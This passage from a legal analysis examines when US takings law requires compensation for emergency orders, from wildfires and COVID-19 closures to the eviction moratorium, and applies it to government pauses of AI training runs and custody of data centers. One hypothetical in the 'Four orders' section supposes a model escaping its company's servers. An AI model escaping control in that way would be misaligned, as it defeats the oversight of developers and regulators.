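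The police power lets a government stop a harmful use of property without paying the owner, even when there is no emergency. Kansas could close Mugler's brewery permanently because it treated brewing as harmful. The necessity defense applies even when the owner has done nothing wrong, but it requires a real and immediate danger. The Army could burn a company's terminals without paying only because the enemy was about to arrive.

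The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most large takings claims against the United States, enforced that limit in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). During a California wildfire in 2008, the Forest Service burned more than 1,700 acres of a company's timberland to deprive the main fire of fuel. The company said it had lost $6.6 million. The trial court dismissed its suit, apparently on the view that fighting a wildfire is always a necessity. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the government had to prove that there was an actual emergency with imminent danger and that its response was actually necessary. The defense would fail if the Forest Service had burned private timber because that was cheaper or more convenient than other ways of fighting the fire. The ruling only allowed the company to continue its suit, but it means that officials can't establish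 necessity simply by declaring an emergency.

Two justices have since questioned how far the necessity defense reaches. In 2020 a fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, and police used explosives, tear gas and an armored vehicle to get in. They did more than $50,000 of damage, which neither her insurer nor the city would cover. A federal appeals court held that the city owed her nothing under the Fifth Amendment because officers had needed to destroy the property to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Baker v. City of McKinney* in November 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Court's older necessity cases mostly involved property that would have been destroyed anyway, such as a house already in the path of a fire, whereas the destruction of Baker's house was necessary but not inevitable. They called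 the reach of the defense an important and unresolved question and wanted more lower courts to consider it first.

Lower courts have changed little. In *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2025), the federal appeals court in Chicago denied payment to an innocent woman whose home police had wrecked while looking for a fugitive. It relied on its own precedent that damage from lawfully executing a warrant is not a taking, so the city didn't have to prove an emergency. Baker eventually won, but under the Texas constitution. In 2025, a trial judge ordered the city of McKinney to pay her about $60,000.

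### Two outbreaks, one payment

The Federal Circuit has also decided two cases about disease control on farms, and the owner won one of them.

In 1983 the Department of Agriculture quarantined part of Virginia to contain avian influenza. The Yancey family raised breeding turkeys there and sold the eggs for hatching. Their flock never caught the disease, but the quarantine cut them off from their customers. They sold the birds for slaughter and lost 77 percent of the flock's value. The department was paying farmers for diseased flocks that it destroyed, so the Yanceys' healthy flock did not qualify. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit held that the quarantine was a taking of the flock under the *Penn Central* test.

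Rose Acre Farms, a large egg producer, lost a similar claim in 2009. After health officials traced salmonella outbreaks to its eggs, federal rules stopped three of its farms from selling fresh eggs for a total of about 25 months. The farms could still sell their eggs for pasteurizing at a lower price. The trial court awarded the company more than $5 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed.

Much of the argument was about how to measure Rose Acre's loss. The trial court found that the farm's profit on the eggs had fallen by 219 percent. The Federal Circuit preferred to look at the value of the eggs, which had fallen by 10.6 percent. Both figures can be correct when margins are thin. Suppose a dozen eggs normally sells for 50 cents and costs 47.6 cents to produce, for a profit of 2.4 cents. If the price drops by 5.3 cents, the eggs lose 10.6 percent of their value, but the profit becomes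 a loss of 2.9 cents, a fall of about 220 percent. A producer with thin margins can therefore make its loss look enormous by measuring profit. The Federal Circuit also gave weight to the fact that the rules protected people from food poisoning.

The Yanceys lost much more than Rose Acre by the measure the court preferred, and their birds were healthy, while Rose Acre's eggs had been linked to sick people. It is hard to say which difference mattered more because *Penn Central* doesn't assign weights to its factors. But a blameless owner with a large loss evidently has some chance of compensation, even in a public health emergency.

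### The COVID-19 closures

In 2020 state governments closed more businesses than they had in any previous emergency, and nearly all of the owners' takings claims failed. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected one within weeks of the first closures, relying on *Tahoe-Sierra*. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a claim by a Mississippi tanning salon that had closed for seven weeks.

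A Michigan case took the longest to finish and produced one of the fuller arguments for the owners. Governor Gretchen Whitmer closed the state's gyms in March 2020 and let them reopen on September 9. A small gym sued on behalf of itself and others like it. It accepted that the closure served a public purpose and was within the governor's power, and argued only that the state should pay for it. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness LLC v. State of Michigan* (2022), the trial judge let the suit continue because the state had produced no evidence for its decision to close gyms and had not explained why casinos could reopen in August while gyms stayed shut.

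The appeals court reversed and ordered judgment for the state. In a two-sentence *Penn Central* analysis, it agreed that the gym's economic loss and upset expectations counted in the gym's favor, but gave them little weight because the closure was "short lived". It weighed them against the closure's purpose of stopping a deadly disease.

In August 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court let that ruling stand, along with a similar one against a bowling alley, by votes of 5 to 2 (Associated Press (2024)). Justice David Viviano, dissenting in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. State of Michigan* (2024), argued that the case should have continued so the parties could gather evidence. He doubted that a gym keeps an economic use merely because its owner could in theory use the room for something else. In a New York case, for example, a federal judge had suggested that a closed strip club could sell sodas outside.

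Viviano also questioned whether *Tahoe-Sierra* fit. A vacant lot is worth about as much after a moratorium as it would have been without one, but a gym that goes bankrupt during a closure gets nothing back when the closure ends. He cited an industry figure that 22 percent of gyms had closed. This seems to be the closed businesses' best argument, and the appeals court didn't really answer it in its brief analysis. But some gyms would have failed during a pandemic even without the governor's order, so each owner would have had to prove how much the order itself had cost. The U.S. Supreme Court later declined to hear the gym's case, which ended the litigation.

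Owners did better when the government had kept them off their own land. In *Alford v. Walton County* (2025), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a Florida county committed a physical taking in April 2020 when it barred owners from their private beaches and had sheriff's deputies enforce the ban. The court refused to make an exception for the pandemic.

### *Darby* and the eviction moratorium

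The largest COVID-19 takings case is about a federal ban on evictions. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords across most of the country from evicting tenants who couldn't pay, reasoning that evicted people would crowd into shelters and relatives' homes and spread the virus. The tenants still owed the rent. After several extensions, the ban ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court found that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

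Landlords sued for compensation. The government argued that it did not owe compensation for an order the CDC had no authority to issue, and that the ban only regulated the relationship between landlords and their tenants. The trial court accepted the argument about authority and dismissed the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived it by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

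Judge Sharon Prost's majority opinion distinguished acting lawfully from acting with the authority that a taking requires. An official's act normally binds the government if it falls within the official's ordinary duties and is a good-faith attempt to carry out a statute, unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. Preventing the spread of disease is the CDC's job. Congress had also extended the eviction ban for a month and set aside $46.55 billion in rental assistance, so it evidently didn't oppose the ban. Prost thought it would be absurd if officials could occupy someone's property, fight for months in court to stay there, and then refuse to pay because they had no right to be there.

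She held that the landlords had described a physical taking, since without the order they could have removed at least some tenants who weren't paying. The Supreme Court had treated three hours a day of access by union organizers as a physical taking, and Prost couldn't see how forcing an owner to house someone around the clock was less intrusive. The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which the Court found no physical taking in a rent-control law for mobile-home parks, partly because the park owners had invited their tenants in. Prost replied that the law in *Yee* still let owners evict people for not paying rent. She added that landlords invite in almost every tenant, so if the invitation settled the matter, no eviction ban could be a physical taking.

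The landlords had expressly given up any claim of a regulatory taking. This was risky, because their takings claim would have failed if the court had called the moratorium a restriction on use. But it let them avoid the *Penn Central* test, under which the moratorium's short duration and public health purpose would have counted against them, as the same factors had against the Michigan gym.

On appeal, the government barely relied on the pandemic in its defense and didn't argue that imminent danger excused payment, so *Darby* doesn't decide how the necessity defense would apply to a long public health order.

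Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions barred payment for unauthorized acts. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an article from a landlords' trade association, reports that he also warned that liability could exceed $50 billion. In June 2025, the full court voted seven to three not to rehear the case. Judge Raymond Chen voted with the majority but thought the Supreme Court should settle the question, as the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) noted. The government then let its deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass on November 3, 2025.

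*Darby* is therefore binding in claims against the federal government, but it decided only that the landlords' complaint was legally sufficient. The two sides are now negotiating over money. By the end of August 2026 the case included 2,633 claims, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, and the deadline to join has passed. Earlier complaints asked for $26 billion. The landlords' lawyer expects something closer to $1 billion, which would average about $380,000 a claim. One dispute is over how long the moratorium effectively lasted, because court backlogs kept some landlords from getting a hearing for months after it ended (Multifamily Dive).

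Courts disagree about whether eviction bans are physical takings. The Ninth Circuit found that a Los Angeles ban was not, which conflicts with *Darby* and with an Eighth Circuit decision (Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won’t Be Taking on This Takings Case*). On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict, over the dissents of Justices Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch. A federal judge in Seattle has since dismissed a similar suit against Washington State and several of its cities (Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*).

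The landlords have a good prospect of payment and the gold mine owners do not, although the mine owners lost all income from their mines for almost three years. The landlords kept their buildings and the right to collect the rent later, and many received federal aid. Their claim is stronger because the order that hurt them left other people living in their property.

### Should the government pay anyway?

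Some scholars think courts are wrong to excuse the government from paying when it destroys property in an emergency. In "Emergency Takings" (2015), the law professor Brian Angelo Lee points out that the government has to pay when it destroys property in ordinary times and when it confiscates property in an emergency. In *Caltex*, the Army burned the terminals and used some of the fuel for the same war in the same week, but the companies received money only for the fuel and vehicles. Lee examines the usual justifications for this exception and finds them inadequate.

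The argument for compensation rests on the *Armstrong* principle. If destroying one house saves a hundred, the owners of the hundred could pay for the lost house and still be better off, and it seems unfair for its owner to bear the whole loss because of where the house stood. An emergency may be an excellent reason to let officials act before anyone has agreed on a price, but it doesn't follow that they should never pay afterwards.

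Defenders of the exception often reply that the property was doomed. A house that would have burned within the hour is worth very little, so its owner loses almost nothing when the fire brigade blows it up. This is a good reason for low compensation in some cases, and it fits *Caltex* fairly well, since the terminals were about to fall into enemy hands. It doesn't apply to the gold mines, because the six companies that won in the Court of Claims had shown that they could have kept mining.

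Another reply is that officials who have to think about money will hesitate. Lawyers have long told the story of the Lord Mayor of London, who supposedly delayed pulling down houses as the Great Fire spread in 1666 because he feared having to pay for them himself. But a city can protect its officials from personal lawsuits and compensate the owners from public funds.

The cost of paying everyone is a more serious objection. When an emergency order hurts most of the population, as the COVID-19 restrictions did, compensation largely means taxing people to pay them back, and the process requires many lawyers and appraisers. The objection is much weaker when an order burdens a few companies and protects everyone else. Harlan made this point about the gold mines, contrasting L-208 with wartime rent and price controls, which had applied to the whole country.

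Courts can also leave compensation to legislatures, which can compare different groups' losses and decide whom to help. Congress helped landlords by funding rental assistance, though the money was slow to reach them. It never compensated the gold mine owners. A bill to do so failed in committee in 1945, and senators' objections kept another from coming to a vote after 1949. In 1952 Congress gave the owners one more year to sue, but they lost in 1958.

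## Applying takings law to a paused training run

A company that sues over a paused training run must first identify the property it lost. Two months of lost progress doesn't count as property. No court is known to have examined which of an AI company's assets do. In the table below, the second column follows the law for ordinary businesses, and the third is inference.

| What the company might claim | Is it property? | Effect of a stop order |
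|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Yes, personal property | They stay where they are but can't train |
| Leased chips or computing time | Yes, as a lease or a contract right | The company pays for time it can't use for training |
| Data center land and buildings | Yes | Other computing can continue there |
| Model weights and training methods | Probably, as trade secrets | They stay secret but go out of date |
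| Signed customer contracts | Yes, if valid | They become harder to perform |
| Future sales and a lead over rivals | Usually not | They may disappear |

The company's lead may be worth more than everything else in the table, and it has the weakest legal protection.

Leasing also affects who can sue. If an AI company rents 10,000 chips for two years and still owes the rent during a pause, the company bears the loss. If the contract lets it cancel when the government forbids training, the cloud provider that owns the chips bears the loss instead.

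### Trade secrets and *Monsanto*

Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is often the only legal protection for what an AI company develops. Copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because they come from a mathematical process and have no human author. Patents cover specific inventions, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how.

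The leading case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that required companies to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data before selling it. The law let the EPA use Monsanto's data to judge rivals' applications and publish much of it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. A new pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop, and only about one in 10,000 of the chemicals Monsanto tested reached the market.

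The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as with other property. Whether the EPA's use of the data would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

- Before October 22, 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and there was no taking.
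- From then until September 30, 1978, the law promised that the EPA would not publish trade secrets or use them for a rival's application. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate payment.
- After that, the law told companies in advance how the EPA could use their data. A company that submitted data anyway could not complain.

The Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after publication, because the value of a trade secret lies in keeping competitors from using it.

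The law also included a procedure for setting a price. Makers of new active ingredients got ten years of exclusive use of their data. A rival could rely on most other data within 15 years of their submission if it offered to pay the company that had produced them. If the two companies couldn't agree within 90 days, either could start binding arbitration, and courts could review the award only for fraud or similar misconduct. A data owner that refused to take part forfeited its claim against the rival. The EPA could register the rival's product before the price was settled.

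Monsanto had persuaded a trial court to block the scheme. The Supreme Court reversed, because the Constitution doesn't require payment in advance and Monsanto could sue the United States later if arbitration awarded too little. The Court read the forfeiture clause as requiring companies to try arbitration before suing. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court held in an opinion by O'Connor that Congress could choose binding arbitration with such limited judicial review.

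On this reasoning, weights that a company keeps secret are very likely property. But a stop order doesn't publish them or give them to anyone, so the company keeps the exclusive access the Court protected. It could argue that the secrets lose value while it waits, but *Monsanto* offers little support for that. If a federal laboratory instead took the weights under a custody order and let a competitor study them, the company would have a claim much like Monsanto's, especially if a statute had promised confidentiality.

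### *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without payment. In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes, and some had tried and failed to copy one another's.

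The federal appeals court in Boston ruled for the companies in 2002, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, applied the *Penn Central* test. The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and no other government published full recipes by brand. Their potential loss was enormous, since a brand such as Marlboro was worth billions. The character of the law decided the case for Torruella, because publication would extinguish the companies' property right and the state hadn't shown that publishing whole recipes would do much for anyone's health. Texas already collected recipes in confidence, and Minnesota made companies report only certain harmful substances. The other judge in the majority favored something closer to an automatic rule.

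Massachusetts argued that, like Monsanto, the companies had a choice, because they could keep their secrets by not selling in the state. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a valuable government benefit in exchange for its data, but that permission to sell a lawful product is not much of a benefit.

This disagreement would matter if Congress required a license for large training runs and made every license subject to unpaid pauses. The government would cite *Monsanto* to argue that the company had accepted the condition, while the company would cite *Philip Morris* to argue that it had been free to train models before the license existed. The government probably has the stronger argument, since a license to do something potentially dangerous is closer to a pesticide registration than to permission to sell cigarettes. But that is an inference, and the Boston court's decisions do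 not bind the courts that hear large takings claims against the United States.

*Philip Morris* also involved a permanent loss of secrecy, which a pause wouldn't cause. The case is useful to an AI company mainly because it shows that a judge may ask for better evidence than a statement that something *could* be dangerous.

AI companies have started to use these cases against disclosure rules. In December 2025, xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed (Musser). A company challenging a pause would likewise have to show specifically what it had lost.

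### Contracts and expected business

The Court in *Monsanto* listed valid contracts among the kinds of property that the Takings Clause protects. But an order that makes a contract impossible to perform usually doesn't take it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During World War I the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for a year, and the buyer lost its bargain. The Supreme Court awarded it nothing, because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. An AI company would have much the same problem if a pause delayed a model that customers had already signed up for.

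Business that a company expects to win has even less protection. The Supreme Court said in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999) that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not. Property owners can normally exclude others, but a company has no right to keep competitors away from next year's customers or to preserve a two-month lead over them.

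This rule is also practical, because nearly every economic law changes who makes money. In an 1870 case over paper currency, the Supreme Court feared that a broad reading of the Takings Clause would stop Congress from changing a tariff or declaring war. *TakeTok*, Marien's paper on the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or face a US ban, recounts this concern.

Lost profits can still be evidence of how badly a restriction hurt property that the company does own. They just can't be the property.

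### Why chips differ from land

A 32-month wait to build costs a landowner only about 12 percent of a lot's value, because land lasts. But if an AI chip is useful for five years, sitting idle for 32 months uses up 53 percent of its life.

The result depends heavily on the five-year assumption. The table shows the share of value an owner loses if the asset earns nothing during the pause.

| Asset | 30 days | 12 months | 32 months |
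|---|---|---|---|
| Land that lasts forever, 5% discount rate | 0.4% | 5% | 12% |
| Chip with an eight-year life | 1% | 13% | 33% |
| Chip with a five-year life | 1.6% | 20% | 53% |
| Chip with a three-year life | 3% | 33% | 89% |
| Chip with a five-year life, rent falling 25% a year, 5% discount rate | 3% | 35% | 73% |

The first three chip rows only count months. The last row is probably more realistic in one respect, because a chip earns most when it is new and nothing better is on sale. If a pause comes soon after the company installs its chips, the company loses the months when they would earn most. Switching a chip off may reduce wear, but it doesn't stop newer chips from outperforming it.

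One weakness in applying *Tahoe-Sierra* to AI is that a chip, unlike a vacant lot, can't regain much of its lost value when the restriction ends. A half-trained model may lose its value even faster if competitors keep working. A company would have to prove these losses with resale prices, rental contracts and its own replacement schedule.

A court might still reject the claim, partly because chips are personal property, a category that covers nearly everything except land and buildings. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court said owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might even make it worthless. It had already ruled in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even though the ban covered artifacts their owners had acquired lawfully. A federal appeals court likewise found no taking when South Carolina banned video poker machines that had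 been legal for decades (Marien). The automatic rule for total losses therefore probably wouldn't help an AI company, even if a pause lasted longer than its chips' useful life.

Under *Penn Central*, 53 percent is not an especially large loss. Owners have lost cases over reductions of 75 percent or more, and the turkey farmers who won their case had a 77 percent loss. The 53 percent figure also assumes that the chips sit idle, but most stop orders would let the company use them to serve customers.

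The parties would also argue about what to compare the loss with. The company would want the court to consider only the chips assigned to the paused run, while the government would want it to consider the whole business. If the run used 100,000 chips that rent for $4.8 million a day, a year's rent would be about $1.75 billion. That could be a third of what the chips are worth but less than 2 percent of the value of a $100 billion company. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the Supreme Court told judges to decide which property to count together by asking what an owner could reasonably expect, and it wouldn't let either side draw the boundaries to suit itself. That case was about two neighboring lots, and it's hard to say how it applies to a computing cluster.

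### Local moratoria on data centers

A local moratorium on building data centers fits the existing cases much better than a pause in training does. The claimant owns land, officials want time to study noise, water or power, and the land will still be there afterwards. *Tahoe-Sierra* covers this almost exactly. The owner may also be able to build a warehouse or an office on the site in the meantime, in which case the land hasn't lost all its uses, even temporarily.

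A developer that already has a permit and has started building is in a stronger position, because many states then recognize a vested right to finish. A company that has bought chips but has nowhere to put them would have a harder time including them in its claim, since the moratorium restricts the land and not the chips. The result of a suit over a local moratorium would therefore be fairly weak evidence of how a court would rule on an order to stop training.

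### What AI companies could have expected

Much of the argument over a stop order would be about whether the company should have foreseen it. The government's best precedent may be *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988). According to Marien, the Nixon administration encouraged a company to build a nuclear plant in the early 1970s. After private investors had spent more than $200 million, later administrations kept it from opening because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The Federal Circuit found no taking, reasoning that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. The same court would hear an appeal over a federal pause order, and the facts are uncomfortably close to the situation of an AI company, which might also say that the government had urged it to build.

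Marien would weigh such dangers heavily, but within the *Penn Central* test rather than as a separate exemption. A judge would ask whether the government had pursued the same aim before and whether the company could have expected this kind of restriction. Marien concludes that the TikTok law was not a taking, because the United States has often restricted foreign commerce for security reasons. He also argues that a young industry shouldn't escape regulation just because nobody has regulated it yet.

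That argument applies only partly to a domestic training run. The government has long stopped dangerous activities, but it has almost never stopped a company from training a model. But AI executives have publicly discussed pauses for years, and a company that has warned investors about a possible pause can hardly claim that a pause was unthinkable.

Musser is less confident than Marien that the government would win. His article is about forced disclosure, and he says the exceptions for emergencies and public health might work as arguments, though very few court decisions address them. He advises legislators to give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court is less likely to strike down the whole law. They may disagree less about pauses than about AI regulation in general, because a pause does not reveal trade secrets, which disclosure can destroy.

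Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyze the problem under due process, the requirement of fair procedure before government deprives someone of property. They think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model before it exists, though money already spent might create one. A half-finished run is harder to classify, because the company has weights but no finished model. Mark and Scher recommend that a licensing law say exactly when a developer's entitlement begins, and that licenses lapse unless renewed.

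This is sensible advice for new permissions, but it can't settle a takings claim. In *Monsanto*, the Court rejected the idea that government can turn private property into public property simply by saying so. A legislature could decline to create a right to finish a training run, but it couldn't declare that a company had never owned its chips. The abstract of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the paper's analysis as a starting point for future work.

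Lawyers agree more readily about outright seizure. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on the mostly libertarian law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that taking half the stock of the leading AI companies would plainly require compensation. It also accepts that government may restrict dangerous uses of AI.

### Four orders

Suppose that a model escapes from one company's servers and an agency, acting under a new statute, stops all large training runs for 30 days. The companies would almost certainly lose a takings claim. Their chips would lose perhaps 2 or 3 percent of their value, and each company would gain some safety from the others' stopping. A company whose own models had not escaped could compare itself to the farmers with healthy turkeys, but its loss would be far smaller than theirs. The main uncertainty is how long the order would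 last. If the agency renewed it five times, a court would probably consider the full six months together, as the Supreme Court did with the two Tahoe moratoria, and the loss would be more serious.

The outcome of a takings claim over a 12-month stop order against one company is harder to predict. If its chips sat idle, the company would lose between a fifth and a third of their value. But its competitors would still be training, so it could probably rent the chips to them, which would shrink the loss that the law recognizes. Most of the damage would be to the company's lead, which isn't property. Under an industry-wide order, it would find fewer customers for idle chips.

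A single company ordered to pause would probably lose, particularly if its own model caused the alarm. The Ohio well operator received nothing after more than six years. Still, this company would have the best claim of any under a stop order, and it could win by showing that officials singled it out without good evidence. The government's argument about the company's expectations is doubtful, because the Ohio operator needed state permits, while an AI company that began training before any licensing law existed needed no permission.

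The company would probably win a takings claim over a custody order on its data center. If federal agents take control of the building and decide what runs there, the order resembles the wartime seizure of Pewee Coal's mine. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the automatic rule for physical takings covers personal property as well as land, so it would cover the chips too. If the government took over the whole operation, the company might also recover for the operation's value as a going concern, as a laundry did after the Army took it over in World War II.

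The company could still lose this case on the necessity defense if the danger was imminent and taking control was the only way to stop it. That defense would be much stronger for the first night than for the fourth month. The government could also deny that it had taken possession. Visits by inspectors to check that the machines are off are probably not a taking, because the Supreme Court has said that ordinary safety inspections usually aren't. Locking out the staff is more likely to be one. If officials copied the weights but left the building alone, it isn't clear which rule would apply. As Torruella noted, the Supreme Court has never ruled out a physical taking of intellectual property, but it applied the *Penn Central* factors to Monsanto's data.

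The June 2026 directive to Anthropic would probably not have been a taking either. The restrictions lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic kept its weights and chips, and its losses were mostly in sales. The government could also cite *Chang v. United States* (1988), in which American petroleum engineers lost their contracts in Libya because of a presidential order. The Federal Circuit found no taking, since relations with Libya had been worsening for some time and the engineers could have foreseen trouble (Marien).

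The comparison with *Chang* is weakest on foreseeability. Anthropic was selling its own product from the United States, and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls unprecedented. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Anthropic could have argued that it had no reason to expect a compulsory order so soon. But a voluntary program is not a promise to leave companies alone, and the ruling in *Monsanto* depended on an explicit promise.

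The letter's lack of detail might have hurt the government's case more. Even Marien, who would usually excuse the government from paying for security restrictions, thinks it should have to name its specific concerns and explain how the restriction addresses them. Anthropic says the letter did neither.

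## Bringing a claim, measuring the loss and finding the money

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress consented to takings claims in the Tucker Act of 1887. The act sends claims above $10,000 to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, a trial court in Washington that hears money claims against the federal government. A single judge decides the case without a jury. The judge can award money but, outside government contract disputes, can rarely order an official to do or stop doing something, so this court could not lift a pause.

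### From complaint to judgment

A company has six years to file, and the court has no power to excuse a late claim. Lawyers can argue about whether the six years start when a temporary order takes effect or when it ends, so a careful company would count from the earlier date. If the order allows exemptions, as the wartime gold mine order did, the company should probably apply for one before suing. Otherwise the government may argue that officials never made a final decision about what the company could do.

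The government usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents, and the judge decides whether there was a taking. The judge often sets the amount of compensation later, after a second round of evidence from rival appraisers. Either side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The process takes years. The landlords in *Darby* sued in July 2021, according to Poist, and are still negotiating over the amount more than five years later. The Arkansas wildlife commission sued over its dead trees in 2005 and secured its award in December 2013, when the Federal Circuit upheld it after the Supreme Court's ruling.

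A claimant can also wait years and recover nothing. *Bass Enterprises Production Co. v. United States* (Gajarsa, 2004) concerned a claim that federal officials had temporarily taken oil and gas leases by delaying drilling permits. The dispute had already reached the Federal Circuit in 1998, and in 2004 the court upheld the dismissal of the claim. Five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for how long a contested claim over a training pause would take. A large AI company could wait that long, but a start-up with one training run might go bankrupt before the first hearing.

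The company may want to block the order as well as collect money for it, but a federal statute, section 1500, bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the plaintiff already has a suit over the same facts pending against the United States in another court. Kaplan considered this statute in *Ministerio Roca Solida v. United States*, where a religious group alleged both a taking and a denial of due process. Under the Federal Circuit's present reading, it matters which suit was filed first. A lawyer can therefore file the money claim first, or wait for the other suit to finish while watching the six-year filing deadline.

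### Suing to block the order

In the first week of a pause, the company would care more about getting the order lifted than about compensation, so it would ask a federal district court for an injunction. The Takings Clause is a poor basis for one because it allows the government to take property if it pays, and payment can come later. The Supreme Court said this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) and repeated it in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A court has no reason to stop a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation, and the Tucker Act provides one for federal takings.

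The company would therefore need another argument, such as that officials had no evidence for the order or no power to issue it. The classic case on lack of power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours earlier, President Harry Truman directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States.

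No statute allowed the seizure. Two laws let the President seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them, and it called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let the government seize plants during labor emergencies.

The government argued that a judge did not need to intervene because the companies could collect full compensation in the Court of Claims if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion rejected this argument for two reasons. Earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could collect in that court when officials had taken their property unlawfully, and running someone else's business was bound to cause losses that would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure. The Court then held that the President had no power to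 seize the mills, and the companies got them back.

An AI company could use both of Black's reasons to argue for an injunction. Possible compensation is no reason to refuse one if the company can't count on being paid, and the harm from losing a month of training is at least as hard to measure as the harm to a steel company.

Speed would still be a problem. The final ruling in *Youngstown* came 55 days after the seizure, which was extraordinarily fast, but a 30-day pause would have ended by then. The trial judge ruled against the government after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. An injunction against a short pause helps only if a judge grants it almost immediately. At that point, officials will be warning of a disaster and the company will have had little time to gather evidence.

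Which statute the government uses also affects how a company can challenge a pause. Congress exempted export control decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. If the government paused training under export control law, the company could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it could not make the more routine argument that the agency had reasoned badly.

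### Unauthorized orders and merely unlawful ones

Compensation is often hardest to collect when the order was illegal, because the Constitution gives Congress control over spending. An official who acts without authority from Congress doesn't represent the government when the owner seeks compensation, so the owner can ask a court to stop the official but can't collect from the Treasury.

Two old cases show how strict this can be. Both appear in the *Darby* opinions, reprinted in the U.S. Solicitor General's *United States v. Darby Development Company, Inc* (2025). In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented a building, excluding the basement, for $4,000 a year, but used the basement anyway. The owners wanted $6,000. Congress voted $4,500 as full compensation, and the Supreme Court refused to award more. In a 1920 case, an army general took land for a post although Congress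 had given that power only to the Secretary of War. The Secretary later approved, but the government owed nothing for the general's acts before the approval.

The rule would defeat most takings claims if every legal error made an order unauthorized. The Federal Circuit prevented this in a dispute over oil and gas leases in Utah. The government had sold the leases to Del-Rio Drilling Programs and others, but the United States held the surface land in trust for the Ute Indian Tribe. Federal officials required the companies to get rights of way from the tribe. In 1983 the tribe stopped granting them, and the officials told Del-Rio that its applications were void. Drilling ended, the leases expired in 1989, and the companies sued for $17 million.

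The trial judge dismissed the takings claim because he thought the officials had misread the law on tribal consent. He held that an owner claiming a taking must accept that the government broke no law except by failing to pay. Bryson (1998) reversed in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs Inc. v. United States*, applying the test that *Darby* later followed. Interpreting the leasing laws was part of the officials' normal duties, and they had apparently done it in good faith, so the government was responsible for the result even if they were wrong.

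Bryson reasoned that officials who break some other law when they take property commit two separate wrongs. The owner can challenge the order as illegal, or accept it and ask for compensation. Del-Rio still had to prove that its leases included a right to cross the tribe's land. If they didn't, the government had taken nothing from Del-Rio.

In *Darby*, Judge Prost distinguished the older cases on the ground that Congress had made its opposition plain in each. In one, the military wanted to expand a base and Congress had twice refused. She also pointed out that *Youngstown* had mentioned a doubt about payment without resolving it.

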